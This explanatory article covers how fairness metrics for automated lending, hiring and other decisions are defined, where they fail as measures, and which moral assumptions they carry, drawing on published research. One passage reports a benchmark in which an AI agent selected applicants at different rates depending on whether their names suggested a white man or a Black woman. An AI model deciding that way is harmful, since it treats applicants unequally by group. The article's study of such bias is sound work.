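# Documenting the value assumptions behind fairness and responsible-AI metrics

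## What is a fairness metric, and what would it mean to document its assumptions?

A fairness metric is a rule for scoring how evenly an automated system treats different groups of people. Lenders, employers and courts increasingly rely on predictions about individuals, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a defendant will return for trial. Researchers devised fairness metrics to check these predictions, and the decisions based on them, for unequal treatment by race, sex or age. Each metric depends on choices about what to count, whom to compare and which errors matter most. Published scores often do not include these choices, and since 2018 several groups of researchers have proposed documents to record them.

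Lending is the field's stock example. Suppose a bank reports that its credit model is fair because it approves 30% of the women who apply and 30% of the men. The figure may be perfectly accurate. A reader of the announcement still cannot tell:

- whether the women and the men who got loans were equally able to repay them, since repayment does not enter into an approval rate;
- who applied. Lenders send offers to some people and screen out others before any application exists. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of the field's definitions and assumptions, point out that a model can pass a fairness test on its applicants while the route to becoming an applicant is unfair;
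- how the refused applicants would have done, because the bank observes repayment only on loans it made;
- what the approvals consisted of. Women may have received smaller loans, or dearer ones;
- whether a smaller group, such as older women or immigrant men, fared worse than the totals for each sex suggest;
- why the bank chose approval rates, and how it scored on the metrics it left out.

The bank could fill some of these gaps with another table of numbers. The last one calls for a reason.

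### The counts behind the metrics

The common metrics use four counts. Suppose a positive prediction means the model expects repayment and the bank approves the loan. A true positive is an applicant the bank approves who repays, and a false positive is one it approves who defaults. A true negative is an applicant the bank refuses who would have defaulted, and a false negative is one it refuses who would have repaid. These labels depend on which outcome the modeller calls positive. If the bank had built its model to predict default, a creditworthy applicant it refused would count as a false positive.

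The base rate is the share of a group that has a given outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives an invented example of 8,000 mortgage applications, where the outcome is repaying on time. The base rate is 33% for experienced workers (2,000 of 6,000) and 10% for young workers (200 of 2,000).

Suppose a model approves 1,800 of the experienced workers, and 1,500 of those repay. That makes 1,500 true positives and 300 false positives. The other 500 repayers are false negatives, and the remaining 3,700 people are true negatives. The true positive rate, the share of repayers the model approves, is 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75%. The false positive rate, the share of non-repayers it approves, is 300 out of 4,000, or 7.5%.

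A fairness metric compares figures like these between groups. In the formulas below, D = 1 means approval, Y = 1 means repayment, A is the group, and the vertical bar means "among".

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | A = young) = P(D = 1 | A = experienced)

The model approves 30% of the experienced workers, so to satisfy the metric in the bank's announcement it would have to approve 30% of the young ones, or 600 people, regardless of how many of them go on to repay.

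Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = young) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = experienced), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Applicants who would repay then have the same chance of a loan whichever group they are in, and the same holds for applicants who would default. Here the model would have to approve 150 of the 200 young repayers and 135 of the 1,800 others. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on designing experiments with fairness in mind, describes the requirement as parity in error behaviour. A looser version, called equal opportunity, compares only the true positive rates.

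Predictive parity requires that a favourable prediction prove correct equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = young) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = experienced)

Of the experienced workers with loans, 83% repay, so the condition requires that 83% of the young borrowers repay too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists this as one half of a stricter condition, sufficiency, which also requires that the share of people refused by the bank who would have repaid be the same in each group.

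When base rates differ, no model that grants any loans can satisfy all three metrics, so a bank that reports one of them has picked it over the others, knowingly or not.

A metric's name does not fully specify how to calculate it. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software package for assessing models, measures departures from demographic parity as either the difference between the highest and lowest group rates or the ratio of the lowest to the highest. Approval rates of 30% and 24% differ by 6 percentage points and have a ratio of 0.8. Rates of 3% and 1.5% differ by only 1.5 percentage points but have a ratio of 0.5. A lender that refuses nearly everyone will therefore have a small difference, even when the ratio shows a large disparity.

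*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends demographic parity to loans with several tiers, where each tier must go to the same share of every group. It also describes a conditional form that compares only men and women with identical credit scores. In another example, a classifier is equally accurate for men and women, at 50%, but its errors are far worse for the women. Which of these readings of fairness a score reflects depends on the evaluation protocol, which includes the data, the thresholds and the scoring rule. Without the protocol, a reader cannot reproduce a score or compare it with another bank's.

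### Fairness and its stand-ins

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) treat fairness as what social scientists call a construct, a quality that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Socioeconomic status is another construct. A researcher who uses income to measure it assumes that wealth, education and occupation add nothing that matters. Using demographic parity to measure fairness requires roughly the same kind of assumption. A metric's construct validity is the degree to which it captures the construct it is named for, and people lose sight of that question once a press release describes "equal approval rates" as "fair". In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) adds that the label itself can do harm, because calling a system fair under a narrow definition makes unequal outcomes look legitimate.

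Arguments about fairness metrics mix two kinds of disagreement. Analysts may agree on what fairness requires of a lender but disagree about which formula expresses it. Or they may defend different formulas because one thinks credit should reach every group in equal proportion and the other thinks it should depend on ability to repay. Jacobs and Wallach hold that recent debates over definitions are mostly of the second kind, disagreements about values expressed in mathematics. They want people to debate those values openly, because conducting the debate in mathematics excludes the people the systems are most likely to affect.

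*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) argues that a concept such as fairness has several conceptions, or specific interpretations, and that an assessor should defend one for the setting at hand before deriving a metric from it. The paper uses insurance as an example. If fairness means that everyone shares all risks, as with some health cover, the assessor should measure how much premiums differ. If it means that people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck, as with car insurance, different premiums for different risks are not unfair, and the assessor needs another metric.

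A metric's assumptions divide in a similar way, into technical and normative ones. A technical assumption is one that evidence could refute. A bank that learns only from loans it made may assume that refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same records. It could check this by lending to a random few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It may also assume that refusing one member of a family has no effect on whether another can repay, which evidence could also refute. A normative assumption is a judgement about what is good, fair or acceptable, and a metric needs at least one before its score can count as good or bad. When the bank adds up its false negatives, it treats every wrongful refusal as equally harmful. In their catalogue, Mitchell and colleagues object that refusing a loan for education is likely to affect a life very differently from refusing a similar-sized loan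 for a holiday home. Data can describe the consequences of each refusal, but someone must still judge how much weight each refusal should get.

Technical assumptions and value assumptions can't always be cleanly separated. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Keeping the entry might well improve predictions, but the rule rests on a view about how long a failure should count against someone. Records of past repayment often cover only formal banks, so they understate the reliability of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally. This is a technical measurement error, but a lender that knows about it and decides that correcting it isn't worth the cost has made a value judgement about which borrowers it matters to assess accurately.

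### From model cards to documented evaluations

Most later work follows the example of the model card, a record of one or two pages that developers release with a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), a different team from the catalogue's, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and presented it at a conference on fairness in January 2019. A card covers the model's intended uses, the data used to evaluate it, and its results for separate groups and combinations of groups. The team wanted developers to state which performance measures and decision thresholds they chose, and why they chose those over others. Their reason was that the operator of a surveillance system may care most about a low false negative rate, to avoid missing anyone, while the people under surveillance may care most about a low false positive rate. They recommended listing all the error rates and saying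 which ones the developers had prioritized and why.

The sample cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* show how easily the reasons for choosing a metric are left out. The card for a smile detector reports four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 and justifies the threshold on the ground that all four rates fall in a similar range there. The card for a classifier of toxic comments names its metric, pinned AUC, and explains that it measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments for each group, but gives no reason for preferring it to another. That card also lists values, including inclusivity and privacy, as guides to the product, but does not connect them to the metric. The paper's one-page summary of the format reduces the question of why a metric was chosen to the heading "Model performance measures". The sample questions on evaluation in Partnership on AI's *ABOUT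 ML Reference Document*, a guide to documentation from a nonprofit coalition, repeat the shortened heading.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the argument from models to evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They argued that evaluation is never value-neutral and traced the judgements made at its different stages. Evaluators decide which harms to measure and how to measure them. Measuring "social bias" by the association of gender with occupations, for example, involves a judgement about where bias does its damage. Evaluators also decide what score is safe enough, and the answer can differ by use, since factual errors may matter more in a news service than in a creative writing tool. Choosing who rates a system's outputs also involves values, because raters often come from a narrow section of the population.

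Weidinger and colleagues concluded from this that identifying and documenting normative choices can provide a basis for accountability, as a first step. They looked to expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected, rather than to the document itself, to make a choice legitimate. Their claim is an argument about what accountability requires, and they did not test whether documentation makes anyone more accountable in practice.

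By 2025 researchers were proposing ways to document evaluations themselves. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, complained that model cards treat evaluation as secondary and offer no structured way to record how developers obtained their numbers or the assumptions behind them. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the inventors of model cards did ask for reasons, but it fits their own example cards. *EvalCards* (2025) found that reports on new language models frequently omit even the name of the metric behind a score, and Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system that assembles records of evaluations from existing sources. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, came closest to a document for a single metric, designing a card for metrics that score explanations of a model's decisions.

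### What a provenance sheet would record

A metric provenance sheet would be a short document that accompanies one metric and states its origin, what it measures, where it fails and whose values it reflects or leaves out. No published standard uses the name, and web and preprint searches up to December 2026 found no other source that does. It is a label for an idea that existing proposals each cover in part. For the bank's announcement, a sheet might read as follows.

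| Entry | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| What the metric measures | The difference between the approval rates of women and men who applied for a personal loan last year, at the bank's current cut-off score. |
| Limits | Leaves out repayment, loan size and interest rate. Covers applicants only. The bank holds no data on ethnicity. |
| Values reflected or omitted | Treats equal access to credit as the goal. Gives no weight to the harm of a loan that the borrower cannot repay. The credit-risk team chose the metric and consulted no applicants. |

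*The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) offers useful questions for documenting any metric's limits: which inputs leave it undefined, what range its scores can take, which inputs produce the best and worst scores, how sensitive it is to small changes, and whether it duplicates an existing metric. For example, if a bank refuses every applicant, the difference between groups' approval rates is zero, which is the best possible score. If the metric is instead the ratio of those rates, the bank has no score, because the formula divides zero by zero.

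The entry on values, a value disclosure, states the judgements behind a choice and whose judgements they are. It is the hardest entry to write, partly because the people whose views are missing are seldom present to point this out. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) suggests that developers start by asking whose interests and values they have assumed without consulting anyone. In the bank's case, these people are the applicants, including those who would be worse off defaulting on a loan than being refused one.

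Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that publishing every metric a bank can compute only postpones the decision, since someone must still judge whether the results are acceptable, which requires knowing which metric matters most for loans. A written reason for choosing a metric gives critics something to dispute, but it can also mislead. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" concedes that a card is only as useful and accurate as its creators are honest, and doubts that any standard format will soon prevent misleading ones. For example, a bank that picked approval rates because they were the only figures that came out equal could still give equal access to credit as its reason.

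## How can a metric fail to measure what its name promises?

Researchers often call the ratio of two groups' approval rates "disparate impact". In American law, the term refers to unintentional discrimination against a protected group, such as women or members of a racial minority. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turned this ratio into a general metric for data sets. A ratio below 0.8 counts as a failure, a threshold that comes from the four-fifths rule American regulators use to screen hiring practices.

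Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that the ratio captures little of the legal concept. A claimant needs statistical evidence, and the two sides can dispute which population to use for comparison. A case about firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, might start from the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and an employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity. A ratio below 0.8 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still labels the ratio "disparate impact" and describes the four-fifths rule as the dominant legal test for adverse impact.

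The 2014 formula also differs from the regulation it came from. Regulators compare each group's rate with the highest group's rate, while the formula always puts the majority group's rate in the denominator. The two methods can give different results when a minority group has the higher rate. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they make decisions, one model selected 50% of the applicants with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.774, so the model fails. If an auditor treats white men as the majority group and puts their rate in the denominator, the ratio is 1.29 and the model passes.

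Comparing refusal rates instead of approval rates also changes the result. A bank that approves 98% of men and 90% of women has an approval ratio of 0.92, well above the threshold, but it refuses women five times as often as men.

The "what it measures" entry on a provenance sheet should therefore give the metric's name, formula, groups, outcome and choice of denominator. It should also name the construct the metric is meant to measure and explain why the score is evidence of it. The entry on limits should list the conditions under which that explanation or the arithmetic fails.

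### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach's account of measurement offers checks for both entries. The first is reliability, which means that similar inputs should produce similar scores. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test-retest reliability, where a second measurement should agree with the first if the construct has not changed. They cite a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, but his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

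Approval ratios can be just as unstable when there are few applicants. If a bank approves five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.8. One more refusal among the women lowers it to 0.6. The regulation behind the four-fifths rule makes an exception for differences that rest on small numbers, but the metric itself has no such exception. *AgentFairBench* reports a ratio of 0.774, but because this came from only 24 synthetic profiles and was the only one of 34 comparisons to fall below 0.8, the paper presents it as a screening statistic and not as a finding about a deployed system. A sheet for this metric should at least give the number of applicants in each group.

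Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. As a measure of fairness in lending, the approval ratio does well on some aspects and badly on others.

A metric that compares approval rates between groups has *face validity*, meaning that its scores look plausible. Most people would be suspicious of a bank that approved one group at half the rate of another.

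*Content validity* is the extent to which a metric captures the whole construct, and the ratio is much weaker in this respect. No single formula is likely to capture a quality that people understand in conflicting ways, and this one omits repayment and the terms of the loan. Jacobs and Wallach add that such comparisons stay within a single system, so they omit the history that shaped it and are unlikely to remedy past injustice. Division also makes a fall from 50% to 40% equivalent to a fall from 5% to 4%, although the first means ten fewer loans for every hundred applicants and the second means one fewer.

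*Convergent validity* requires a metric to agree with already validated measures of the same construct. Agreement between the ratio and the difference in approval rates would be weak evidence, because both are calculated from the same two approval rates. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem in criminal justice, where risk scores that all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes will tend to agree and share the same error.

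A metric lacks *discriminant validity* when its score reflects something other than the construct. Suppose the bank starts advertising to students, and many young women with short credit histories apply. The approval rate for women falls, and so does the ratio, even though the bank judges each application as it did before.

A model can also predict the wrong quantity, even when it satisfies group fairness criteria (Coston, 2026). For example, a hiring model trained on past decisions may predict whom managers used to hire rather than who would do the job well. Coston's *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* proposes a statistical test for such cases. The test compares a model's errors in predicting acceptable outcomes, such as grades, with its errors in predicting something it should not predict, such as race. The model passes only if there is good evidence that it predicts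 every acceptable outcome better. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but did not pass for race. The result for race is inconclusive because a sound model can also fail to pass.

*Predictive validity* and *hypothesis validity* both concern a metric's usefulness. A metric has predictive validity if its scores predict related facts that are not in its formula, and hypothesis validity if they support established hypotheses about the construct. If the approval ratio measures fairness, banks with low ratios should have more discrimination complaints upheld against them. Jacobs and Wallach concede that the line between the two is not always clear.

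*Consequential validity* concerns what happens once people use the scores. A bank under pressure to reach a ratio of 0.8 could lend to women who can't afford the repayments. It could also discourage women with weak credit records from applying, which would raise the ratio without any extra loans. Similarly, when American school districts used effectiveness scores to decide which teachers kept their jobs, teachers responded by teaching to the test.

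A metric can pass these checks in one setting and fail them in another, so *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) recommends that designers specify the contexts in which a metric is not valid. It also recommends that they involve people from affected communities throughout the measurement process.

### Six simplifying assumptions

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging to see how researchers evaluate models. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. Accuracy and closely related measures were the most common type of metric, appearing in 76 papers. Only 31 papers reported tests of statistical significance, and 26 gave error bars or another measure of variation. Few papers reported results for separate subgroups, and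 the review found no fairness analyses.

The team then identified six assumptions someone would have to make to treat accuracy on a test set as evidence that a model suits a real application. Each assumption replaces a broad question with a narrower one. The team illustrated them with an imaginary app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantries.

| Assumption | What it hides | A question about the grocery app |
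|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism: only the model's direct effects matter | How developers obtained the data and treated the workers who labelled it; human rights and other obligations | Did blind people take part in the design? |
| Abstractability from context: inputs, predictions and correct answers describe the situation fully | Feedback between the model and its users; disagreement about the correct answer | Will the app steer users towards products it recognises well? |
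| Input myopia: the input stops mattering once the model has made its prediction | Differences between subgroups; rare but dangerous cases | Do people with medical diets get more wrong answers? |
| Quantifiability: one number can express the effect on each person, and an average can express the effect on everyone | Harms and benefits that have no common scale | Does accuracy reflect the dignity that comes with independence? |
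| Equivalent failures: all errors are equally bad | Severe errors among trivial ones | Does the app confuse pasta shapes, or foods that could cause an allergic reaction? |
| Test data validity: the test sample resembles real use | Sampling bias; changes in the data over time | Do the test images resemble photographs taken by blind people? |

Hutchinson and colleagues inferred these assumptions from published papers. Many of the researchers probably wanted to compare learning methods, and they may not believe that accuracy shows a model is fit for use. The danger is that a developer copies their evaluation without noticing that it was meant for a different purpose.

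Fairness metrics avoid some of the six. The approval ratio avoids input myopia because it separates applicants by group. It keeps most of the others, since it reduces the bank's conduct to one number, counts a small loan the same as a large one, and is informative about next year only if next year's applicants resemble last year's. It also doesn't count errors at all, which is a bigger omission than treating them all alike.

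Hutchinson and colleagues want evaluators to document their assumptions and to add other evidence where they cannot avoid making an assumption. If the harms from false positives and false negatives cannot be measured on a common scale, evaluators should report the two kinds of error separately. Even a few comments from people the system affects can be valuable alongside the numbers.

### Faults in the arithmetic

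A metric can also fail for mathematical reasons. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* draws on studies of recommender systems, which choose the jobs or articles that a person sees. Researchers have used more than 30 metrics to judge the fairness of these systems. Some are undefined for certain inputs because they divide by zero. Others are supposed to range from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair) but cannot reach either end. If the possible scores run only from 0.3 to 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks middling but is close to the worst possible. Some metrics stay near 0 no matter how unfair the recommendations are.

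The first three questions cover invalid inputs, range and extremes. For the approval ratio, the answers depend on which version the bank uses.

| Question | Women's rate divided by men's | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs make the calculation invalid? | Any in which the bank approves no men | Only those in which the bank approves nobody |
| What is the range, and how should a reader interpret it? | From 0 upwards, with no maximum. Equality is 1, and scores of 0.5 and 2 are equal disparities in opposite directions | From 0 to 1. Equality is 1, and the score does not show which group did worse |
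| Which inputs produce the extremes? | 0 when the bank approves some men but no women. The score grows without limit as the men's rate approaches zero | 0 when the bank approves some people in one group and none in the other. 1 whenever the rates are equal, even if the bank approves everyone |

Both versions also need at least one applicant from each group, because a group with no applicants has no approval rate.

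A zero denominator can hide the worst results. Suppose a bank approves 20 women and no men in one month. The first version has no value for that month, so an analyst who leaves blanks out of the annual average drops the most unequal month of the year. The second version gives that month the worst possible score, 0. If the bank refuses everyone, neither version has a value, and no replacement is obviously right. A score of 1 would record equal treatment, but it would also make a bank that lends to nobody look perfectly fair. The sheet should state the rule for such cases before anyone computes a score, and reporting no score may be the most honest rule.

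The fourth question is how sensitive the metric is to changes in the input. The ratio is very sensitive when approvals are rare. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the bank approves 10 men and 8 women, the ratio is 0.8, and two more loans to women bring it to 1. If the bank approves 500 men and 400 women, the ratio is again 0.8, but two more loans to women raise it only to 0.804.

The last question is whether the metric duplicates another. The ratio of approval rates overlaps with the difference between them, but the two measures are not interchangeable. Readers can calculate either from a sheet that gives both approval rates. Those rates don't show whether similar individuals received similar treatment, and the recommender studies found that group metrics could not replace metrics of fairness between individuals.

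*The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* calls its questions a bare minimum. A metric could have a clear range and no invalid inputs and still have little to do with fairness.

### Measures without harms or thresholds

These problems extend well beyond the approval ratio. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) is a scoping review, a survey that maps what a field has produced. The researchers searched computing literature from January 2017 to August 2023 for measures of 11 ethical principles. They also added some influential earlier work and papers that experts suggested. They screened 1,618 papers by title and abstract, read 593 in full and kept 257, from which they extracted 791 measures.

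Four principles account for about 90% of the measures: fairness (46.4%), transparency (21.1%), privacy (14.2%) and trust (10.6%). These shares overlap slightly because some measures address more than one principle. The other seven principles, which include dignity, responsibility and sustainability, together account for roughly a tenth.

The measures also concentrate on the model and its output. Of the 791, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% how users interact with the output, and 16.2% the data. A measure can fall into more than one category. The concentration is greatest for fairness, where 87.5% of measures assess the model or its output. Rismani and colleagues object that harm can come from how the parts of a system interact, even when each works as intended. For example, a highly accurate model may still do damage if users defer to it too readily.

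The link to harm was weaker still. The team found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. The HONEST score, for example, is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It can indicate a hazard, but it does not measure the effect on people who read the sentences. The finding applies only to the papers in the review, most of which set out to propose or apply measures. Following users over time is a different and more expensive kind of study, and researchers elsewhere may have made the connection. Still, anyone who adopts one of these measures will usually have to assume that it is connected to harm.

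Only 213 of the measures, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the score, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Most of the criteria concerned fairness and required some form of equality between groups. Real systems rarely achieve exact equality, so practitioners use rules of thumb such as the 80% threshold. Criteria for transparency were often vaguer, for instance that a good explanation should be "stable". Rismani and colleagues accept that thresholds depend on context and that not every measure needs one. They object when measures used to detect hazards lack thresholds, because evaluators need to know when a score should change a decision.

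Some of the review's categories depend on interpretation, as the team acknowledges. The lead author coded most of the measures, and another team might have linked some to different harms. The 26.9% figure is probably among the more reliable results, because the absence of a stated criterion is easier to check than the type of harm. The review's search ended in 2023, before most work on evaluating AI agents.

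### Why practitioners reject published instruments

*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners who choose these measures at work. A system does representational harm when it demeans a social group, depicts it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. The practitioners, interviewed between June and August 2024, evaluated systems built on large language models. Most worked for big technology companies or AI start-ups, and all were in North America or Europe. They discussed published "instruments", a term that covers datasets, metrics, benchmarks and software tools.

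Every participant had rejected at least one instrument because of doubts about its usefulness, and no single instrument had more than two users in the group. Their reasons included:

- Validity. Many instruments did not clearly define what they measured. One participant examined a dataset for gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Others found mislabelled examples.
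- Contamination. Half the participants were uncomfortable with public datasets and benchmarks because a model might already have trained on them, so that a good score could reflect memory.
- Specificity. All 12 had turned down instruments that did not fit their setting. Tests that suited casual conversation, for example, missed situations that arise in a workplace.
- Interpretation. One participant described ending up with a number and having to decide "when will this number become problematic?"
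- Action. Some gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no clear way to reduce it.

Practitioners rarely considered reliability in these decisions, although research has repeatedly found such instruments unreliable. Harvey and colleagues suggest that practitioners rejected instruments for other reasons before checking their reliability.

The sample was small and probably skewed towards people who had run into difficulties. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 potential participants and interviewed one of them. The interviews can show why people reject an instrument but not how common each reason is, and the team doesn't claim that they do.

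Other teams don't use fairness metrics. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), another interview study, found that some developers inferred fairness from accuracy or other general performance measures, and some used no metric. A model can be highly accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes on one small group, so calling an accuracy score a "fairness check" is a clear case of a misleading name.

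Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish a precise definition of the concept being measured, along with their evidence of validity and reliability. They also want designers to show how scores are distributed on familiar datasets and to explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8. These recommendations draw on measurement theory and experience in clinical research. They did not test whether such documentation would have changed the participants' choices.

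Some participants had practical reasons for not using existing tools, datasets or benchmarks. One participant's company had promised not to send customers' data to outside tools, and another participant had to recreate a dataset because of licensing rules. Others had no time to look for existing instruments, so they built their own. One employer wanted a short list of cases that the system must never get wrong, which large benchmarks don't readily supply.

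## What moral assumptions do the common fairness metrics carry?

A fairness metric can be precisely defined and correctly calculated without showing why an unequal score is wrong. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) point out in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that researchers usually argue for a metric from its mathematical properties and rarely explain its moral assumptions. Those assumptions mostly concern what people deserve and how well the data describe them.

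### Two views of the data

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes decision-making in terms of three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, such as intelligence or perseverance in college admissions. The observed space contains the stand-ins a college uses in practice, such as test scores and school grades. An algorithm uses these stand-ins to choose an outcome in the decision space, such as admission or rejection.

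Calling a decision fair requires an assumption about the construct space, and Friedler and colleagues describe two common worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get," the records reproduce the real differences between people, apart from small errors, so if young workers have weaker credit histories, they are less able to repay. Under "we're all equal," ability has nearly the same distribution in every group, so a gap in the records must come from the way people measured it. Research on the SAT, an American college entrance test, found that its verbal questions work differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. Records can also exaggerate a real difference, so the two worldviews don't cover every case.

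"We're all equal" can also mean that groups may differ in ability, but the college should decide as though they did not, because the causes, such as a poor local school, were outside the students' control. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. A value disclosure would need to separate them, since the earlier reading is a technical assumption and this one is normative. Following the economist John Roemer, Friedler and colleagues suggest that the underlying disagreement may be about when in life institutions should level the playing field. A college that wants to level it at admission has reason to assume equality, while one that holds applicants responsible for their efforts up to that point has reason to take their scores at face value.

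### What people deserve

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, connect the metrics to equality of opportunity, the ideal that people's prospects should depend on things for which they are accountable and not on circumstances such as sex or social class. They compare what a person receives with what that person deserves:

advantage = benefit received − benefit deserved

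Under a version of equality of opportunity derived from the philosopher John Rawls, people who deserve the same should have the same chance of each level of advantage, whatever their group. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities that come from bad luck, compare people by their rank within their own group. Suppose two women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, have seven and five. Alice should have the same job prospects as Bob under the Rawlsian version, but the same prospects as Ben under the luck-egalitarian one, because she and Ben are each the best-educated of their sex.

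Several metrics follow from this scheme once someone decides what counts as the benefit received and the benefit deserved. Heidari and colleagues leave it to democratic decision, or to experts and stakeholders, to determine what people are accountable for.

### Demographic parity

The moral case for demographic parity is that no group deserves favourable decisions more than another. Heidari and colleagues interpret it as assuming that everyone deserves the same benefit, where the benefit is the decision itself. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups are equal in the construct space (the true traits that decisions are meant to depend on), equalising their decisions guarantees that the whole process does not introduce differences between them. If one group is in fact better at the task, the guarantee fails, and some of its members will get worse decisions than less able people in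 the other group.

Under demographic parity, members of a group with weaker records gain the most approvals, but some may regret being approved. In the earlier mortgage example, parity required the bank to approve 600 young workers, at most 200 of whom could repay, so at least 400 would default. Demographic parity does not account for these defaults or for how the bank reached its decisions. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals.

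Hertweck and colleagues object that "we're all equal" blurs two claims: that groups have the same innate potential, and that they have the same abilities by the time they apply. They call what happens in between, from schooling to parents' connections, "life's bias". They borrow an example from the researcher Reuben Binns, in which women appear less likely than men to repay loans. Lenders may allow men to pay late, in which case the records make men look more reliable than they are. Or women may more often be single parents, in which case the records are right and the gap comes from the structure of society. In that second case, parity makes sense only to someone who thinks the gap is unjust.

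Theories of justice differ on which gaps are unjust. If parents in one culture read to their children more than parents in another, and the children do better as a result, a luck egalitarian may object to the inequality while others see nothing wrong with it. Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to argue that injustice in people's backgrounds does not always call for parity, and that parity can be right without such injustice. They therefore reject the rule that parity is required exactly when groups start with equal potential and either mismeasurement or injustice has separated them. This means a bank can't justify the metric merely by pointing to an unjust gap.

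### Equalised odds

Someone who defends equalised odds holds that people who would have the same outcome deserve the same chance of a favourable decision. On this view, the benefit deserved is the recorded outcome (1 for repaying, 0 for defaulting) and the benefit received is the decision. Heidari and colleagues' condition then compares decision minus outcome across groups, among people with the same outcome. Because the outcome is constant within each comparison, subtracting it does not affect how the groups compare, so the condition is equivalent to equalised odds.

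The people most likely to gain are those whose good conduct a model fails to detect. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) describes a hypothetical insurer whose male and female customers are equally likely to file a fraudulent claim. Its fraud detector clears 79% of honest claims from men and 57% of those from women. Demographic parity would make the problem look smaller because it compares the overall shares of claims flagged, which are much closer, at 31% for men and 38% for women.

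Equalised odds depends heavily on the accuracy of the recorded outcomes. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers a model that predicts reoffending from arrests. If police are much more likely to arrest one group for the same crime, the records overstate that group's reoffending, and a model could have equal error rates against those records and still reproduce the distortion. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) includes a similar example from health care, in which risk scores used the cost of patients' care to stand in for their need for care. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the scores understated how ill Black patients were. Equal error rates in predicting cost would not have revealed this problem.

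Data can also accurately reflect an unfair situation, as Ruf and Detyniecki note. In the mortgage example, a model that satisfies equalised odds approves 285 of the 2,000 young workers, or 14%, compared with 30% of the experienced workers. If young workers repay less often because employers give them insecure contracts, a bank that relies on this metric accepts the effect of those contracts as a fair reason to refuse these workers mortgages.

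### Predictive parity

The usual argument for predictive parity is that a favourable prediction should mean the same thing for every group. Lenders benefit because they can rely equally on approvals in every group, and borrowers get some protection from loans they can't repay. Like equalised odds, the metric uses recorded repayment without correcting for errors or bias in the records.

Predictive parity is harder to derive from equality of opportunity. Heidari and colleagues derive a stricter condition, which also covers people who receive unfavourable predictions. In their account of equalised odds, people deserve their actual outcome and receive what the model predicts. For the stricter condition they swap these roles, so that people deserve what the model predicts and receive their actual outcome. This reading is luck-egalitarian rather than Rawlsian because the benefit people deserve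 now depends on the model.

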